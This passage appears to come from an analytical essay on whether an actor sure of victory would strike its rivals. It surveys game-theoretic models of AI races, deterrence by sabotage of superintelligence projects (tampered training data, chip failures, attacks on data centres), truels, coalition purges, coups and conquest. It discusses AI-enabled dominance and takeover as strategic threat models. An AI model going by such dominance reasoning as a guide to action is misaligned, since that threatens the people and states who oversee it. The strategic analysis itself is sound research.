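The required prize is 20 if r = 1, but 70 if r = 0.9 and 270 if r = 0.5. So the size of the catastrophe matters again if there is any chance that the rival will hold back. Tan accepts a similar point. According to him, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that restraint can be stable before a race begins if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that his model describes a race already under way. He also expects a leader to become cautious if it can verify that its rival is far behind.

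The result also depends on Tan's assumptions about how the prize is split and how safe the players think they are. If the follower kept a quarter of the prize, the required prize would double from 20 to 40, and with an equal split no prize would be large enough to make leading worthwhile. If the players differ in how safe they think they are, the catastrophe no longer cancels out of the decision, but it can speed up the race. A player that puts its own chance of alignment at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.5 expects to reduce the danger by deploying first. With D = 500, that benefit is worth 50, five times the cost of deploying, so this player would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing.

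The absence of a second strike is an assumption of the model. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, argues that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon before a rival noticed and reacted. States can keep their nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks, and an attempt to block the launchers by other means would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. A nuclear reply would harm the leader because it had led, so that harm would not cancel out of the leader's decision. Tan shows, in analysing legal liability, that a penalty on the leader alone raises the prize needed to justify deployment.

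*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that advanced AI might undermine retaliation by revealing the positions of submarines and mobile launchers, or by making missile defence good enough to stop a counterattack. Nobody has shown that these capabilities are feasible. If they are, they would remove the protections that Schelling wanted both sides to have.

### Sabotage before the weapon exists

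A rival that expects to lose its ability to strike back could act while it still has it. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each nuclear power could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position. Rivals have reason to stop a state from building a superintelligence because the state could dominate them if it controlled the system, and could destroy them if it lost control.

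The threatened attack is preventive and would begin with spies finding out what a rival was building. Insiders or hackers might then tamper with training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished system performed badly. If that was not enough, a state could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb it. Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that a project could protect itself. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build, cost hundreds of billions of dollars and remain open to sabotage during construction.

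A state whose project is sabotaged may lose only what it has invested, which is less than it would lose to nuclear retaliation. If the project costs 10 and rivals have a 90 per cent chance of disabling it, the attempt is still worthwhile for any prize worth more than 100. World domination would presumably be worth more than that to a state that wanted it. The threat of sabotage may therefore fail to deter an attempt, although the sabotage could still prevent it from succeeding. The state risks losses comparable to D only on the higher rungs, where the attacks could lead to a wider war.

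Hendrycks and his co-authors say states would have to maintain the arrangement deliberately. They recommend that governments tell each other which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake. They also want states to agree not to fortify their projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

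Delaney reduces the proposal to three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as its rival. The claims are that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, that it will respond with attacks that delay American development by at least six months, and that the United States will then back down. He gives the first claim about a 70 per cent chance of being true, and the second and third about 60 per cent each if the earlier claims hold. The chance that all three hold is therefore about 25 per cent. These figures are personal judgements, but they show how quickly confidence falls when a threat depends on several uncertain steps.

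Rivals have to act before the leader is safe from sabotage, so detection matters more for sabotage than for retaliation. Delaney expects China to watch American laboratories closely, and probably to succeed. However, he reports that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts about whether current methods will lead to superintelligence, so China could observe the work and still underestimate it. A sudden algorithmic advance could also leave too little time to respond. The leader might even avoid provoking a response by expanding in small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack. Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. Russia does not know which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably go further if it knew that none would.

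China has also issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American leaders might assume it was bluffing. China could show it was serious by starting with cyberattacks and escalating gradually. But each further step would increase the risk of American retaliation, so China might hold back, especially if it thought it could soon catch up by copying or stealing the leader's work. Delaney thinks a democratic government might accept a joint slowdown to avoid war, but might also refuse one to avoid being seen to give in.

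Nuclear weapons complicate the proposal whether or not they would still deter attacks after superintelligence is developed. If they would, the lagging state has less reason to fear domination and less reason to attack. If they would not, it has a strong reason to attack now, but attacking is dangerous because the leader's nuclear weapons still work. The threat to attack is most credible if the lagging state is convinced that its own deterrent will soon fail and believes that limited sabotage will not start a nuclear war.

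### Parties the actor has not noticed

An actor that could certainly disarm all its known rivals would not have to worry about sabotage or retaliation from them, but it might not know about every rival. With W = 100, c = 10 and V = 60, a certain victory is better than peace by 100 − 10 − 60 = 30. If a strike might also provoke an unknown party to inflict a loss of 200, a 15 per cent chance of this cancels the advantage. Only the risk added by the strike counts, because an unknown party that would attack anyway gives the actor no reason to hold back.

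The problem of unknown parties is familiar from the Dark Forest argument, named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, which holds that a civilisation that detects another should strike it at once. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) examined sixteen treatments of whether to strike and found that ten assume a known set of players. Some of the others argue informally that an attacker must allow for witnesses it has not detected. Jebari and Asker (2024) suggest that seeing one civilisation nearby is evidence of many more, and of some mechanism that keeps them from attacking.

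Dam models an actor that wants only to survive as long as possible. It has located one rival and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. Time runs in steps, a first step and n later ones, and the actor gets through any step in which nobody attacks it with probability a. Dam compares two courses and defines m as the extra time, in expected steps, that the better one gives if no unobserved party acts. An unobserved party acts if it attacks the actor, helps it or strikes the rival. For n of at least two and a rival close enough to reply in the next step, the better course keeps its lead, whatever else the actor believes, if and only if the probability that it gives to an unobserved party acting is no more than

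m / (m + a(n − 1)).

Both courses give the actor the same first step and the same chance of reaching the second, so unobserved parties can make a difference only in the n − 1 steps after the first. At worst, they would destroy the rival immediately, then attack the actor if it had taken the favoured course and protect it if it had not. This would put the favoured course behind by almost a(n − 1). If they act with probability w, the favoured course is certain to stay ahead only while (1 − w)m is at least wa(n − 1), which rearranges to the threshold.

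Dam's main example should be an easy case for striking. The rival is known to attack in every later step, and each attack destroys the actor with probability 0.99. The actor's strike succeeds with probability 0.9, and a is also 0.9. With two later steps, the calculation over all three steps is as follows:

| Course | Chance of reaching the first later step | Chance of reaching the second later step | Expected steps, including the first |
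|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 0.9 | 0.730 | 2.63 |
| Do neither | 0.9 | 0.008 | 1.91 |

The margin m is 0.722 and a(n − 1) is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.722/1.622, or about 0.445. An actor that sees a 40 per cent chance of an unobserved party acting should strike, whatever it thinks such a party would do. At 50 per cent, whether it should strike depends on what it expects from that party. The threshold falls to 0.398 over six later steps and to 0.039 over two hundred.

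The threshold falls so far because distant steps add little to the actor's gain from striking. With a 10 per cent chance of dying in every step, the actor can expect to last only about ten steps even in peace, so m stops growing. But the model allows a helper to make the actor almost perfectly safe, so the possible gain from another course keeps growing with n. If the actor can rule out help, the threshold barely changes, from 0.471 over two later steps to 0.474 over two hundred. The figure of 0.039 therefore depends mostly on the possibility of unknown protectors, who seem less likely than unknown enemies. Distance also matters, because over six later steps the threshold rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if unobserved parties are too far away to respond before the fifth.

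Above the threshold, some but not all beliefs about the unobserved parties favour another course. An actor with good reason to think that these parties would ignore its strike can go ahead at any probability. Dam also shows that a strike can protect the actor that makes it. The strike may reveal the actor to a weak attacker, which attacks first. A stronger attacker may then look for another target because it is less sure that the actor will still be there. In one example, this raises the actor's expected time from 1.97 to 4.87 out of seven steps, even though the actor threatens neither attacker.

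The same limit applies to arguments for peace. With a partner that returns cooperation, the threshold for collaborating instead of doing neither is 0.459 over sixty later steps. Dam therefore recommends neither striking nor restraint. The result also has an exception for an actor that knows every course but one would destroy it, since that actor has nothing to lose by taking the remaining course. The aggressor in the example does not meet this condition because it has a small chance of surviving each attack.

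Several features of the model limit how well it applies to states or conspirators. The actor cares only about how long it survives, whereas the old argument is also about gain. Striking does the actor no harm unless the strike itself kills it, and no attack is certain to succeed, which rules out the perfectly reliable weapon of the old argument. The beliefs that overturn a case for striking can also be extreme, such as the belief that strangers will rescue actors who hold back and punish those who attack. For an actor that seldom expects strangers to intervene, the threshold may be too high to affect its decision.

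Dam agrees that a fixed list of players is appropriate if the actor has observed everyone able to act within the period that matters. A government may come close to this when it counts the states that could respond to a nuclear attack with their own missiles. A conspirator who cannot tell which officers would resist is much further from it, even if he knows all their names.

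## Coalitions among three or more rivals

An actor that knows all its rivals still has to predict whether they will combine against it. Game theorists often study this problem with the truel, a duel among three people who each choose whom to shoot. Brams and Kilgour's 1997 article *The Truel* surveys the game's many versions, including several in which the most accurate shooter is the least likely to survive.

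### Three shooters

In a puzzle on the website Futility Closet (2010), three shooters hit their targets one-third of the time, two-thirds of the time and every time. They take turns firing, from least to most accurate, until only one is alive. The least accurate shooter has the best chance of surviving if it fires its first shot into the air.

The middle shooter then fires at the best, who would otherwise kill it on the next turn. With chance 2/3 the shot hits, which leaves the weakest and the middle shooter in a duel that the weakest begins. In such a duel the first to fire wins with probability x/(x + y − xy), as Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, shows, where x is its accuracy and y its opponent's. Here that comes to 3/7. With chance 1/3 the middle shooter misses and dies, and the weakest has one shot at the best before the best kills it. The weakest therefore survives with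 probability

2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63.

The middle shooter survives with probability 24/63 and the best with only 14/63. The weakest does worse if it aims at anyone.

| First shot by the weakest | Weakest survives | Middle survives | Best survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the air | 39.7% | 38.1% | 22.2% |
| At the best | 31.2% | 54.0% | 14.8% |
| At the middle | 26.5% | 25.4% | 48.1% |

If the weakest shooter hit the best one, the middle shooter would fire next and win six times in seven. The weakest does better here by holding fire, because the other two are more dangerous to each other than the weakest is to either.

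Each shooter's chance of winning depends on the order of fire. Ferguson gives an example with accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If the shooters draw lots for a fixed order, the weakest wins 48 per cent of the time and the middle shooter does worst, with 19 per cent. If they draw lots before every shot, both weaker shooters aim at the best, who wins 30 per cent of the time against 37 per cent for the weakest. The two weaker shooters in effect form a coalition without any agreement. In another version, the shooters choose their accuracies one after another before a truel with a random order of fire. The last to choose could have nearly perfect aim but chooses an accuracy a little under one half, which raises its chance of winning from 40 to 42 per cent.

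Weakness is not generally an advantage, however. *Distribution of winners in truel games* reports that, among shooters of varying accuracy, those with perfect aim win most often when the order of fire is random, but not when it is fixed.

The truel usually does not end in peace either. In *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000) consider shooters who never miss, and who want above all to survive and then to have as few surviving opponents as possible. If the number of rounds is fixed, no equilibrium leaves all three alive, whether they fire in turn or simultaneously. In a single round fired in turn, the last shooter fires if the others have held back, because nobody can shoot back afterwards. The others foresee this and act sooner. When the shooters fire simultaneously over several rounds, all three die.

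An enforceable ceasefire could save all three players if they fire simultaneously. No two of them can be sure of killing the third and both surviving, because the third may shoot one of them at the same moment, so no group can guarantee its members anything better than a general ceasefire. Retaliation deters attack in this case, as it does in Schelling's account of nuclear weapons, but the players still need someone to enforce the agreement. If they instead fire in turn for one round, the first shooter can kill a victim before the victim shoots back, and the ceasefire is unstable even with enforcement.

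### Fear of being next

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) showed how a group can stay at peace without enforcement. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) describes their model as one of ruling groups, such as a junta after a coup. Any set of members with more power than everyone else combined can remove the rest with certainty. The survivors can then do the same to one another, and promises to spare a partner are not binding.

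Suppose three members hold 45, 35 and 20 per cent of the power. Any two of them can remove the third, but the stronger of the two will then remove the weaker. In every pair, the weaker partner foresees this and refuses to join, so no purge begins. If one member held more than half the power, it would need no partner. In this model, where the winner loses nothing by fighting, it would remove the other two, as the old argument predicts for an actor certain to win.

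Larger groups can be stable for the same reason. Take four members with powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3. The strongest has slightly less than half of the total of 41, so it needs help to remove anyone. But once any other member is gone, it would outweigh the remaining two and could remove them both, so nobody will help it. The three weaker members have 21 between them and could remove the strongest, but the member with 11 would then outweigh the other two, who have only 10 together. Those two therefore refuse, and all four members remain.

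This peace is delicate, because a small gain in strength by the weakest members can lead to the removal of the strongest. If the two weakest had powers of 8 and 4 instead of 7 and 3, together they would outweigh the member with 11. They could then help to remove the strongest member without fear of being purged next, because the remaining three would be a stable group. The strongest could not prevent this by striking earlier, since anyone who helped it would still face a later purge.

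In this model, fear of further exclusions may not restrain a hundred people who share power, contrary to what Bostrom expected. Suppose the hundred are almost equally strong, so that a larger group always outweighs a smaller one. In a group of two, the slightly stronger member removes the other. A group of three is therefore safe, because if two removed the third, the weaker of them would be removed next. Groups of four, five or six are unsafe, since three of their members can remove the rest and then stop. The next safe sizes are 7, 15, 31 and 63. Among a hundred near-equals, 63 could therefore remove the other 37 without fearing another purge. Fear of being next protects everyone only if the purges have no obvious stopping point and members know each other's strength and reason many steps ahead.

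### When the weaker side can win

Polborn and Polborn drop the assumption that the stronger side always wins. In their model, attackers with combined strength a defeat defenders with combined strength d with probability

a^α / (a^α + d^α).

The exponent α measures how much greater power helps a side win a fight. A side with 60 per cent of the power wins 60 per cent of the time when α = 1, about 69 per cent when α = 2, and almost always when α = 20. Members at peace share the benefits of rule in proportion to their power, and fighting destroys nothing. If α is above 1 and only two members are left, the stronger attacks, because its chance of winning everything exceeds its peaceful share. Members who join in a purge therefore know that they will have to fight each other afterwards.

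Let X, Y and Z hold shares of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45, with α = 2. If X and Y attack Z together, they win with probability 0.55²/(0.55² + 0.45²), or about 0.60. If they win, X then has to fight Y, and wins with probability about 0.25. Attacking is therefore worth only about 0.15 to X, so it prefers its peaceful share of 0.20.

| Conflict | Value to X (peace gives 0.20) | Value to Y (peace gives 0.35) | Value to Z (peace gives 0.45) |
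|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y against Z | 0.147 | 0.452 | 0.401 |
| X and Z against Y | 0.128 | 0.225 | 0.647 |
| Y and Z against X | 0.059 | 0.355 | 0.586 |

Y and Z, however, both gain by removing X. They win 94 per cent of the time, and Y then has a 38 per cent chance of beating Z. Under the assumptions of Acemoglu et al., Y would have had no chance of beating Z and would have refused to join. Here, the chance of beating Z makes Y willing to join, even though Y will probably be removed too.

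The purge raises Y's prospects only from 0.35 to 0.355. If every fight destroyed 5 per cent of what was at stake, Y could expect about 0.32 from the purge and would refuse. If every fight destroyed 12 per cent, however, the purge would become attractive again, because Z would no longer gain by turning on Y after X was gone. Y could then count on keeping its share of what remained, worth about 0.36, and Z would also do better than in peace. Polborn and Polborn note that the losses from fighting discourage attacks but also protect partners from each other, and so can help a coalition to form. In the two-player bargaining models, by contrast, greater losses only made settlements easier to reach.

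Defensive coalitions form more readily. If one member attacks both others and α is above 1, the other two always do better by fighting together. Z, with 0.45 of the power, would win such a fight only 40 per cent of the time, so it does not start one. With 0.60 it would win 69 per cent of the time and would attack. A member gains by attacking everyone at once only if it holds more than half the power and the war does not destroy too much of the prize. If war would destroy a seventh of the prize, a member with 0.60 would do slightly better by staying at peace.

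### Attacks that force others to take sides

A member can also attack one rival alone. The third party can then no longer choose between war and peace, but it can join either side or wait and fight the winner.

With the same three shares and α = 4, no pair would agree to a purge. X would expect only 0.07 from joining Y against Z, compared with 0.20 under peace. But if Y attacks Z anyway and X stays out, X will most likely have to face Z, and its prospects fall to about 0.05. X therefore joins Y in a war it would have voted against, and Y's prospects rise from 0.35 to 0.62. Polborn and Polborn suggest that some states entered the First World War in this way, because they preferred peace but were unwilling to stay out once others had begun fighting.

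They also show that the third party never gains by joining the stronger side. It would share the risk of the fight and then have to face the stronger opponent anyway, whereas if it waited, that opponent might lose. This result holds only because a winner cannot credibly promise to reward or spare an ally. If it could, joining the stronger side could make sense.

A strong actor can also defeat its rivals one by one if those not under attack wait. Suppose the shares are 0.24, 0.27 and 0.49. At α = 2, the strongest would win about 48 per cent of the time against both rivals together, slightly less than its peaceful share. But if it attacks the middle member alone, the weakest can expect 0.25 from staying out and 0.23 from helping. The weakest therefore stays out, and the strongest can expect to win both fights 62 per cent of the time. The two weaker members could deter an attack on both of them,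 but they do not join forces when only one is attacked. At α = 1.2, superior strength counts for less, so the strongest is less likely to win two fights in a row and leaves both rivals alone. No other attack benefits the attacker either, so the three can share power.

Polborn and Polborn find that such stable divisions are rare. There are none when α is below 1, because the weakest member's chance of winning a fight against both others is then greater than its share of the benefits. There are almost none when α exceeds 20, because the middle member can force the weakest to help it against the strongest. Between these values, they report that stable divisions are most common when the two weaker members together are only slightly stronger than the strongest, but that even then they are a small part of the possible divisions.

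Their map of stable divisions probably overstates stability. It classes shares of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 as stable at α = 2.2, but by their own payoffs the strongest member could raise its prospects to about 0.60 by attacking the middle one, since the weakest would stay out. They also assume that a member who declines to attack can expect peace to last, but a member who expected an attack later would accept worse odds now. Polborn and Polborn prove that if every member gets at least one chance to start a conflict, accounting for such expectations cannot make an unstable division stable.

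The finding shows that mutual distrust, which was enough to keep the peace when the stronger side always won, is a poor safeguard when the outcome of a fight is uncertain. It does not predict that most real ruling groups will break up, because members of the modeled groups cannot write laws, buy one another off or make any agreement that lasts beyond the current round, and in the main model they lose nothing by fighting.

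### Taking a share instead of eliminating a rival

A coalition may want to take a rival's resources more than it wants to eliminate the rival. Niou and Ordeshook (1990) and Jordan (2006) model coalitions that, if strong enough, can take resources from outsiders and divide them among their members. In Polborn and Polborn's summary of these models, the stronger side always wins, but the victim may keep some of its resources.

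In Niou and Ordeshook's model, a distribution of resources is stable only if one actor holds exactly half. For example, if three actors hold 50, 30 and 20 percent, neither the largest nor the other two combined can overpower the other side. The largest could join one smaller actor to rob the other, but if it took anything for itself, it would hold more than half and could then rob its partner, so the partner would refuse. If the partner kept everything they took, the largest would have nothing to gain.

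This lets a threatened actor survive by giving up part of its share. With shares of 45, 35 and 20, the weakest could raise the strongest to exactly half by giving it 5. The weakest would keep 15 and no longer have to fear a coalition against it. Such a transfer cannot save a victim in Polborn and Polborn's model, where members cannot pay one another to keep the peace and the losing side gets nothing.

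An actor may also gain by making itself weaker. Polborn and Polborn mention a 2019 working paper by Xinyu Fan, in which actors can destroy some of their own power to make an alliance credible. Suppose three actors have 42, 30 and 28 units of power, and the stronger side always wins. The weakest will not help the middle actor remove the strongest, because the middle actor could then overpower it. But if the middle actor destroys 2 of its 30 units, the two are equal and neither can overpower the other. The weakest can then safely help remove the strongest, and each of the two allies can expect half the prize.

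These results complicate the old idea of a balance of power, in which states combine to stop any one from becoming dominant. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that such balances tend to form whether or not anyone intends them. In *Conflictual Peacetime International Politics*, Özgüler (2013) notes that formal models have usually led to different conclusions, and that Powell, studying how three states choose sides, found no general tendency to balance.

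Özgüler's own model is more favorable to Waltz. Each state divides its military resources among its possible opponents and tries to be as secure as it can. If no state is stronger than all the others combined and all of them pursue their security vigorously, every pair of states ends up directing equal resources against each other. With strengths of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for example, the strongest could direct 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 against the other three, which would direct the same amounts back, while the second and third directed 0.7 against each other. Özgüler describes all the states in this outcome as equally insecure. The model concerns how states arrange their forces in peacetime and does not settle whether one would come to another's aid in a war.

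### Acting together in time

A coalition that cannot protect its members may still deter an attack by threatening to avenge them. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, considers a coalition whose members must vote before they retaliate. If the attacker gains B when they do nothing and loses C when they retaliate, the coalition deters it only if the probability of retaliation is at least

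B / (B + C).

When B and C are equal, deterring an attack requires at least a 50 per cent chance of retaliation. Suppose each of four coalition members would vote to retaliate with probability 0.8, independently of the others. If the rule requires all four votes, the chance of retaliation is 41 per cent, too low to deter the attack. If it requires only three, the chance is 82 per cent, which is high enough.

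A rule that makes retaliation easier also makes mistaken retaliation more likely. If each member of a four-member coalition has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking an accident for an attack, the coalition retaliates wrongly 34 per cent of the time if it needs only one vote, compared with about 0.4 per cent if it needs three. In Aambø's simulations of a coalition this size, a simple majority usually gave the best balance between retaliating by mistake and failing to retaliate against a real attack. The simulations assume that members judge independently, although real allies share intelligence and influence one another. If an attack destroys two of the four members, a rule that requires three votes also makes retaliation impossible.

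Joint strength therefore matters only if enough of the coalition is left to use it. The shooter with perfect aim in the opening puzzle survives only 22 per cent of the time because it fires last. If it fired first, it would kill the second-best shooter and then face a single shot from the weakest, so it would survive 67 per cent of the time. If it could also hit both opponents at once, it would be certain to survive. Its aim is the same in all three cases, but it survives more often when its opponents have fewer chances to shoot before it has finished.

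An actor that can remove all its rivals at once has no coalition among them to fear, unless it depends on helpers who could combine against it. But rivals who expect such an actor to emerge can unite against it earlier. Suppose X, Y and Z again hold 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45, with α = 2, but everyone expects Z's share to rise to 0.60. Z will then attack the other two, which makes waiting worth only about 0.08 to X. X earlier refused to join Y against Z because an attack was worth 0.15 to it and peace was worth 0.20. Now that peace will not last, X joins Y because attacking is worth more than waiting, even though it still fears Y.

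The rivals have to notice the change while they are still strong enough together to act on it. Z has reason to conceal its growing strength, or to attack Y before X is convinced of the danger.

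## What acting alone costs

An actor that no rival or coalition can stop still gains from striking only if W − c > V. Much of the cost c comes from people other than the rivals. The actor needs helpers to carry out the attack and govern afterwards, and one of Bostrom's reasons for restraint was the danger these helpers pose to one another. Winning can also be worth less than it seems if the defeated rivals were useful or new challengers soon appear.

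### Helpers who may change sides

*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik 2009) models a dictator who governs with a coalition of supporters and can use her position to take power from them. They can threaten a coup, but they see her actions only imperfectly. If they rebel at every suspicious sign, they will sometimes risk their lives against a ruler who has done nothing wrong, but if they let doubtful signs pass, she can gain power a little at a time. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016) attributes her success in this model to poor information combined with a commitment problem. Svolik distinguishes contested dictatorships, where the threat of a coup still restrains the ruler, from established ones, where the ruler has become too strong for the threat to be credible.

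A related model by Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, shows how her dependence on helpers changes with her own strength. The ruler holds a share λ of all power, and staying in office takes a share κ, which is more than half. She therefore recruits allies who hold κ − λ between them. Those left outside hold 1 − κ, so they need another 2κ − 1 from among her allies to govern without her. The fraction of allies who must desert is

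ρ* = (2κ − 1) / (κ − λ).

An ally who stays loyal receives b if the ruler survives and nothing if she falls. An ally who rebels receives the challenger's offer, minus a punishment r if the rebellion fails. Each ally judges the offer with a small private error. An ally who is indifferent between rebelling and staying loyal cannot tell whether the others value the offer more or less, so he considers every possible number of rebels equally likely. He therefore puts the chance of failure at ρ*, and allies rebel if the offer seems worth more than ρ*(r + b).

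Suppose that κ = 0.6, that the punishment is 2 and that the offer is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 2. If the ruler stops paying her allies and they consider rebelling, the model gives these results:

| Ruler's own share of power | Share she needs from allies | Fraction of allies who must desert | Chance that a rebellion succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 50% | 50% |
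| 0.30 | 0.30 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.39 | 0.21 | 95% | 5% |

Once her share passes 0.40, nobody can govern without her. She resembles the lone actor of the old argument only when her share passes 0.60, because she then needs no allies.

Below that point, she keeps her promises only if she cares enough about the future. If allies receive benefits in proportion to their power, and a crisis wipes out all benefits in one period out of ten, a ruler with 20 per cent of the power keeps her promises if she values next period's income at 62 per cent or more of this period's. A ruler with 39 per cent of the power must value it at 86 per cent or more.

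The allies' threat to rebel also harms both sides when the ruler is honest. Only she can see whether a crisis has emptied the treasury, so her allies must consider rebelling whenever she claims that it has. In the example, a ruler with 0.20 of the power faces a 5 per cent chance of being overthrown in each period even if she never cheats. Boix and Svolik argue that councils and legislatures prevent these rebellions by letting the allies check her claims. They add that such bodies stop working if the ruler becomes too strong. The Soviet Politburo kept its formal rules after Stalin's purges of 1936–38, but he decided who attended, where they met and what they discussed.

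Soldiers have to choose a side much faster. Singh, in *Seizing Power*, drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and concluded that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that people on the ground find it hard to tell whether a coup is succeeding, and that picking the losing side is extremely dangerous. Many therefore join whoever they expect to win, whatever they think of the cause. For example, an officer who values serving his preferred side at 10 and would lose 100 by ending up on the losing side will desert once he thinks his side's chance of winning has fallen below 45 per cent. Plotters can exploit this by seizing a broadcasting station and announcing that they have already won.

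Singh disagrees with Boix and Svolik about how much such announcements can achieve. Boix and Svolik doubt that shared expectations decide rebellions where the stakes are so high, and put more weight on the balance of power and on what each side can offer. Their model has only one equilibrium because each ally judges the challenger's offer slightly differently. If all the allies knew exactly what the offer was worth, the rebellion could succeed or fail over a wide range of offers, depending only on what the allies expected of one another. A broadcast that everyone hears, and knows everyone else has heard, brings the situation closer to that case.

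Singh's account also weakens the claim that needing helpers restrains an actor that is sure to win. If everyone believes the actor will win, soldiers have a strong reason to join it, so it can recruit them easily. Their main remaining reason to refuse is fear of how the actor will treat them afterwards. If the actor's certainty depends on a secret weapon, it doesn't get this recruiting advantage until it reveals the weapon.

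Powerful helpers do not always restrain a ruler either. Kaire (2022) argues in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* that regime members who lack cohesion can lose their influence over a dictator, even where power is widely shared. A failed coup can also leave them worse off. Timoneda and Chin find that dictators' personal power increases greatly and quickly after failed coups, which show the ruler who is dangerous and provide an opportunity to act against them. In Boix and Svolik's model, by contrast, a failed rebellion changes only who the ruler's allies are.

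### Power sharing without an enforcer

The allies' threat restrains a ruler only if they would benefit from carrying it out when the time comes. Luo (2023), in *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, studies when this holds if no court or constitution can enforce an agreement. A ruler and an opposition divide spoils worth 1 in every period. The ruler's power, p, is her chance of winning a fight. The loser is eliminated, and the winner takes all the spoils from then on, minus a one-time loss of k. The opposition gets fewer chances to fight as the ruler grows stronger. When it cannot fight, the ruler can sometimes raise p to any level up to a physical limit, which depends on factors such as military technology and geography.

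The opposition is tempted to fight before its chances of winning fall. If k = 0.5 and both sides value next period's spoils at 90 per cent of this period's, fighting is worth 0.475 of the spoils per period to the opposition when p = 0.5, but only 0.095 when p = 0.9. A ruler who wants peace must therefore convince the opposition that she will not take the next opportunity to grow stronger.

Luo finds that the ruler can do this only if the physical limit is neither very high nor very low. If it is very high, a ruler who reaches it has little to fear from the opposition, so the threat of punishment does not deter her. If it is very low, a further power grab would do the opposition little harm, so the opposition has little reason to fight over one. In between, the two sides can settle on a lower limit that the ruler respects because crossing it would start a war. Several such limits may be possible,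 and unless the physical limit is fairly low, the two sides may fail to settle on one. If the opposition expects a power grab, it fights, and a ruler who expects it to fight has no reason to hold back.

In this model, technology that makes rulers stronger can therefore make a power grab either less or more likely. A moderate rise in the physical limit can make restraint easier, because the opposition has more to lose from a power grab and is readier to punish one. But if the limit rises until victory is nearly certain, power sharing ends, which supports the old argument in that extreme case.

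### Fighting, producing and taxing

The bargaining models treated the prize as something that already exists, such as a territory. But much of what rivals want has to be produced first, and people cannot produce while they are fighting. The economist Jack Hirshleifer's *The Paradox of Power* (1991) described two sides that each divide their resources between production and arms. Their combined production creates a common income, and their arms determine how they split it.

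For example, let each side have 100 units of resources and receive a share of the income equal to its share of the arms. If E₁ and E₂ are the amounts that the two sides devote to production, the income is

(E₁^(1/s) + E₂^(1/s))^s,

where s measures how much each side's work adds to the value of the other's. At s = 1 the two outputs simply add up. In equilibrium each side puts 50 units into arms, whatever the value of s. Now suppose that one side can eliminate the other at no cost, but that the other's work is lost with it.

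| s | Income of each side when both arm | Survivor's income after eliminating the other | Income of each side when neither arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 100 | 400 |

When s = 1, eliminating the rival doubles the survivor's income, since it no longer has to spend half its resources on arms. At s = 2 it leaves income unchanged, and at s = 3 it halves it. An actor therefore earns more by eliminating an armed rival that produces much the same things, but less by eliminating a trade partner whose skills complement its own, even if that partner is armed. In every row, disarming the rival and sharing the income equally is at least as good as eliminating the rival, but only if the rival can be trusted to stay disarmed.

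This result holds only if the rival's work is lost when the rival is eliminated. If the rival's resources are land or machines that the survivor can run equally well, the survivor collects the whole income, which is 200 at s = 1 and 800 at s = 3, and is better off eliminating the rival in every row. An actor deciding whether to spare a rival therefore needs to know how much of the rival's wealth would keep producing without its owner.

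Hirshleifer also found that poorer contenders often do better in such conflicts than their resources suggest. If one side has 120 units and the other 80, with s = 1, each puts 50 into arms and ends up with an income of 50. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, Stergios Skaperdas (1992) showed that two sides may leave each other in peace even in a single encounter if arms are not effective enough to justify the lost production. He also found that, other things being equal, the side with less productive resources tends to have more power, because it gives up less by arming. The actor best placed to strike may therefore not be the one that would use the winnings best.

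A conqueror may prefer to keep the defeated at work and tax them. Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) compares roving bandits, who take everything and move on, with a stationary bandit, who controls a territory and robs the same people every year. If he took everything, his subjects would stop producing, so he does better by taking a regular share and protecting them from other thieves. Olson's example was Feng Yuxiang, a warlord in 1920s China who used his army to suppress roving bandits.

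Suppose subjects would produce 100 a year untaxed and 100(1 − t) when the ruler takes a fraction t of their output. His revenue is 100t(1 − t), which is highest at a rate of one half, when he collects 25 a year. If a road costs him 5 a year and raises potential output to 140, his revenue rises to 35, so he gains 5 a year by building it. He could instead seize his subjects' assets, worth 200, which would end production for good. Ignoring the road and any preference for money now, taxing beats seizure only if he expects to rule for more than eight years. Olson argued that real autocrats also have reason to confiscate wealth when they do not expect to last.

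Olson's argument explains why a conqueror would let people live and prosper, but not why he would share power with them. Olson's bandit has already won. The productivity of subjects is therefore an objection to the claim that an actor certain to win would destroy its rivals, but not to the claim that it would subdue them.

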